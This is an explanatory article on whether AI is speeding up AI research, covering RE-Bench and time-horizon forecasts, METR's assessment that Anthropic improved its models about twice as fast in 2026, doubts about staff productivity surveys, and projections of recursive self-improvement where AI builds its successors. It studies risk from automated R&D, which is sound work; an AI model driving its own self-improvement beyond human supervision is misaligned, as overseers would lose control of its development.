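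Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't speed up research enormously. Another listed many places to look for improvements, including architecture, data selection, optimizers and hyperparameters, but said testing them would still take compute. Much of this is the incremental work that starter-code tests imitate, so the compute shortage affects that work as well as major new ideas.

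The interviewed researchers disagreed most about how much better a lab could use the chips it has. Researcher 1 thought running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5 percent, while researcher 3 thought the speedup would be tenfold. Small experiments would gain the most from automated coding, because writing the code often limits them. Large ones would gain less, since researchers usually find most of the bugs at small scale first. One interviewee warned that some techniques work only in large models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences, may do nothing for GPT-2 but works for GPT-4.

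The interviewers recruited only five people, all through their own networks, and Forethought thinks this sample best represents researchers who already expected fast progress. Even this group expected 900 times as much labour to make progress only 2 to 20 times faster. Agents that took over only incremental code work would presumably speed up progress less, unless their improvements freed a great deal of compute.

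### Could the speed-up feed on itself?

All of these calculations treat the agents' speed as fixed. If faster research produces better agents, and those agents speed up research further, a modest initial gain could compound.

If agents do all the research, whether progress keeps speeding up depends partly on the returns to research effort, r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with wide uncertainty. Using the average of the underlying figures, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about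 a year and a half, provided that r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared.

Limited compute is the most likely reason for this calculation to be wrong. If labour supplies only a third of research effort, a 1 percent increase in labour raises total effort by about a third of a percent. Dividing those values of r by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the level needed for acceleration. A published summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the original estimates, describes a similar correction that also cuts r about threefold, to below 1. The correction assumes a σ of 1. If labour and compute were strong substitutes, it would shrink as agents took over more of the research.

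*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much research productivity would have to rise with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. This could happen without full automation. In the paper's data, making training 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points. If each point made research about 15 percent more productive, 6.5 points would multiply research productivity by roughly 2.7 as well, and the cycle of improvement would sustain itself.

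Cunningham and his co-authors estimated the actual figure by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey over the 16 points the index had risen since early 2025. That gives about 9 percent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), so the loop was not yet strong enough. Even 9 percent is probably too high, because Cunningham's team thinks the staff overestimated their gain, and because making people four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive. If labour is a third of the input and compute stays the same, the gain in research is only about 1.3 times at a σ of 0.5 and 1.6 times at a σ of 1. But the team also says that the return per point has been rising, so the average may understate its current level.

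The loop could also be stronger for some skills than for others. The paper describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which agents rapidly get better at optimizing algorithms and other work that is easy to check, while harder-to-check abilities improve at the usual rate. Scores on starter-code tests would be among the first to rise, so a forecaster who relied on them would probably overestimate how fast other abilities were improving.

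### How *AI 2027* used RE-Bench

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, came with a forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI system that can do all the coding a lab's best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods, called "benchmarks and gaps", extrapolated RE-Bench scores to estimate when agents would saturate the test, then added time for each remaining difference between the test and real work at a lab.

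| Gap | What agents still need to learn |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish much longer projects |
| Engineering complexity | Work in large, complicated codebases |
| Feedback loops | Manage without supplied tests or scores |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other |
| Specialization | Do the particular projects that frontier labs do |
| Cost and speed | Run in large numbers, much faster than human engineers |

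The forecasters also allowed time for difficulties that the list had missed.

Starting from the benchmark and adding time for each remaining gap is a better use of a starter-code test than treating a high score as proof that agents can automate research. The gaps closely match the differences between the tests and incremental lab work, and the forecasters had to estimate how long each would take to close. They had little data for those estimates, so they took the starting date from the benchmark and relied mostly on judgement for the rest. Adding the estimates together is correct only if each one covers just the extra time needed after the earlier gaps have closed. Labs work on all the gaps at once, and progress on long projects probably helps with large codebases too.

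The first half of the method has held up fairly well. Ten months after the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its RE-Bench runs, although METR's pass mark is easier to reach than the best human score. The gaps were also real, since eight months later OpenAI's agents still failed to complete about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Nobody can yet judge the forecasters' estimates for the later gaps, because those gaps haven't closed.

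The same forecasters released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It relies mainly on METR's time horizon rather than RE-Bench, their earlier starting point, and extrapolates that horizon to the point where AI can automate coding. Chan, Winter and colleagues extrapolate the same measure, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. They project that by mid-2028 AI systems could complete tasks that take a human expert several months.

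Time horizons have no maximum score, so they remain useful after a benchmark like RE-Bench is saturated, and they measure the first gap directly. They help less with the other gaps because METR's tasks are still more self-contained than a lab's. They also don't measure how much faster research will go once agents can do long tasks. The AI Futures Model needs further assumptions about experiment compute and research taste to estimate that.

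## What does the measured acceleration inside labs show?

The bottleneck formula relies on guesses about how much of the work agents do and how much faster they do it. A more direct approach is to measure how fast a lab's models are improving and compare that with their earlier pace. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

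### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November and is based on work done between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

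METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, histories of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of code written and spending on agents. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Some of the records attributed progress to particular staff members, which might help show whether a lab improves through a few people's large ideas or many people's small fixes, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

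Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other labs go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the public version probably lacks the evidence that would best show how much incremental code work contributes. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should. Full access might not have settled everything, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

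### How METR measured the pace

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three recent models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

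METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Results from the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace of progress.

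The interval understates the true uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A combined index also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across its tasks, because solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a big advance only if they are much harder than the rest. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well.

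The estimate also fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its later gains look too large. Or other labs may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the Anthropic-only figure would be the better guide to Anthropic. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

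METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If part of the measured acceleration is a return to a normal pace, it is a poor basis for predicting another doubling.

The index's most relevant feature for starter-code tests is that it covers well-specified tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade. If AI helps a lab most with abilities that are easy to check, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness on messier work. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. It also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates had recently increased further and cases where the index had risen more slowly than models' real-world impact.

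METR therefore treated the 1.9 figure as one piece of evidence. Most project staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team had some disagreement about this assessment.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

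METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level, and other causes would account for the rest. METR calls the figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on an estimate.

The 80 percent figure did not come from an experiment. METR confidently ruled out the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training compute could still have been growing, but its growth didn't speed up enough to explain the change. METR's interviews and surveys were also consistent with AI having caused a doubling, though METR judged that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR weighed these causes using evidence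 that isn't public, so an outsider could reasonably accept "probably more than half" and put little weight on the exact number.

METR was told that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A lab can apparently double, or nearly double, its pace of improvement without automating its researchers.

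One interview gives a rare indication of how assistance can do this. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments that would each have taken a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. This suggests that before agents, coding time limited which ideas got tested, at least for some experiments. For example, a researcher with ten ideas that each took two days to code would have needed a month to try them all, so she would have picked three or four. With an agent writing the code, she can try all ten in a week if she has enough chips.

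This supports the premise that speeding up a lab's coding makes its models improve faster. It is weaker support for starter-code tests, because implementing a new experiment is mostly prototype engineering, while those tests mostly involve improving code that already works. Agents may also have contributed by making kernels faster or tuning training recipes, but Anthropic chose to withhold "exactly what is driving the speedup," in McCandlish's words.

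### Why do staff report a gain of 12 times?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how productive AI made them. In October, their average estimate was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

A gain of 12 times for individuals and about 2 times for the company can both be true. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55 percent of the work and changes nothing else, the bottleneck formula gives

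speed-up = 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

The 55 percent is an illustration, chosen to produce the right answer, so it is not evidence that improving code makes up 55 percent of lab work.

A shortage of compute could produce the same gap even if AI sped up everything the staff do. If labour supplies a third of research input and compute the rest, making all labour 12 times as productive would multiply total research effort by about 1.4 if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, or by about 2.3 if it is 1.

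More research also doesn't guarantee proportionally better models. An employee might use AI to make twenty charts where she would previously have made two, but the extra eighteen may not change any decision.

Code output is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own view, tried to infer researchers' gains from how much code Anthropic produced. A commenter argued that if coding had taken half of people's time, and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. If a company produces much more than twice as much code, its staff must be either replacing other work with coding or writing less valuable code, and the number of lines doesn't show which.

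The figure of 12 times is also very weak evidence. METR noted that staff put little effort into their answers, and a few very high answers can pull up an average. If eight people report 5 times and two report 40, the average is 12, although most of them reported less than half that. An earlier Anthropic survey of heavy AI users had a similar skew, with a median reported gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3. A post by the LessWrong user wunan quotes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who discussed those results in November 2025 and suspected that the numbers were inflated.

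People can also misjudge whether AI helps them at all. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか* reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown doesn't show how agents in late 2026 affect speed. But the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong on tasks they had just finished, so there is little reason to trust a quick vote about a much vaguer question.

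METR had already criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May 2026 to argue that its models were not very capable of automating research. Anthropic's February Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers from its models, argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations.

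The review also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that substantial acceleration could come before full automation. Six months later, METR reported something very similar. The review recommended that future surveys use larger samples and more precise answer options, and that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning. The October result came from an emoji poll, which doesn't meet that standard, but METR treated it as loose evidence and didn't base its estimate of 2 times on it.

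### What had Anthropic estimated?

Anthropic published several figures of its own in 2026, in Risk Reports and in system cards, the documents it releases with new models.

| Document | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 system card | Claude Mythos Preview represents about 6 months of progress in 2.2 months |
| August Risk Report, public version | Research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
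| August Risk Report, private version | Just below 2 times, possibly more |
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR's November assessment | 1.9 times on the index, about 2 times overall |

The writer Benjamin Todd read the Opus 4.7 entry off Anthropic's index. It is 2.7 times the usual pace, but one unusually good model can produce a very high figure over such a short period. Todd noted that outsiders had judged the same model to be on trend. A commenter pointed out that both conclusions came from Anthropic's own data points, so the disagreement was about how to read the trend.

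Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference therefore doesn't mean that METR, an independent evaluator, found an error in Anthropic's calculation.

The August report is a more serious case. Brinsa writes that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily assume a figure as low as 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, quotes METR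 as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. McCandlish wrote in response to the assessment that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much." He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

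### Is full automation close?

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI R&D may be accelerating towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. He sees the doubling as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario and consistent with what the labs had been saying. He also emphasizes that METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute over the next 12 months.

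That last finding bears on the dispute about whether a shortage of chips will stop faster coding from speeding up research. It is some evidence against an imminent shortage, and METR had access to internal data that people on both sides lacked. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

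Mowshowitz quotes several people who drew similar conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford stressed that labs have better models than the public and use them with perhaps 10,000 times as much compute, so outsiders would tend to notice an acceleration late. The result was also higher than some careful forecasters had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR says a marked acceleration would have surprised it, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that other inputs would have to grow very fast to cause one.

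Todd projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Claude led about 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. A straight line through those points reaches 100 percent in early 2028. An S-shaped logistic curve through them passes 90 percent around early 2027 but might never reach full automation. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and humans still supervise the work that Claude "leads."

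A second doubling could be harder than the first. In the illustration with 55 percent, AI is 12 times as fast at its share of the work. At that speed, its share would have to grow to 82 percent for research to go four times as fast. Faster agents would help only a little, since even instant ones would need to do 75 percent. The remaining work probably includes much of what people have found hardest to hand over to AI. But agents improved quickly during 2026, so their share may still grow quickly.

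Naam doubts that full automation is near, though his case rests on OpenAI's and Google's data because Anthropic hasn't published enough detail. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because testers can grade them automatically, and that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) takes a middle position. He considers METR's central finding significant but thinks it is unclear how well it applies to more complex work.

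Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post from 20 November, that public models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Naam's short horizons and METR's doubling are compatible. Agents can speed up research even if they often fail, as long as people can spot the failures quickly and the successes save enough time. A researcher might give agents thirty short jobs a day, throw away six of the results and still test several times as many ideas as she could alone. For full automation, agents would have to choose the thirty jobs and notice the six failures themselves.
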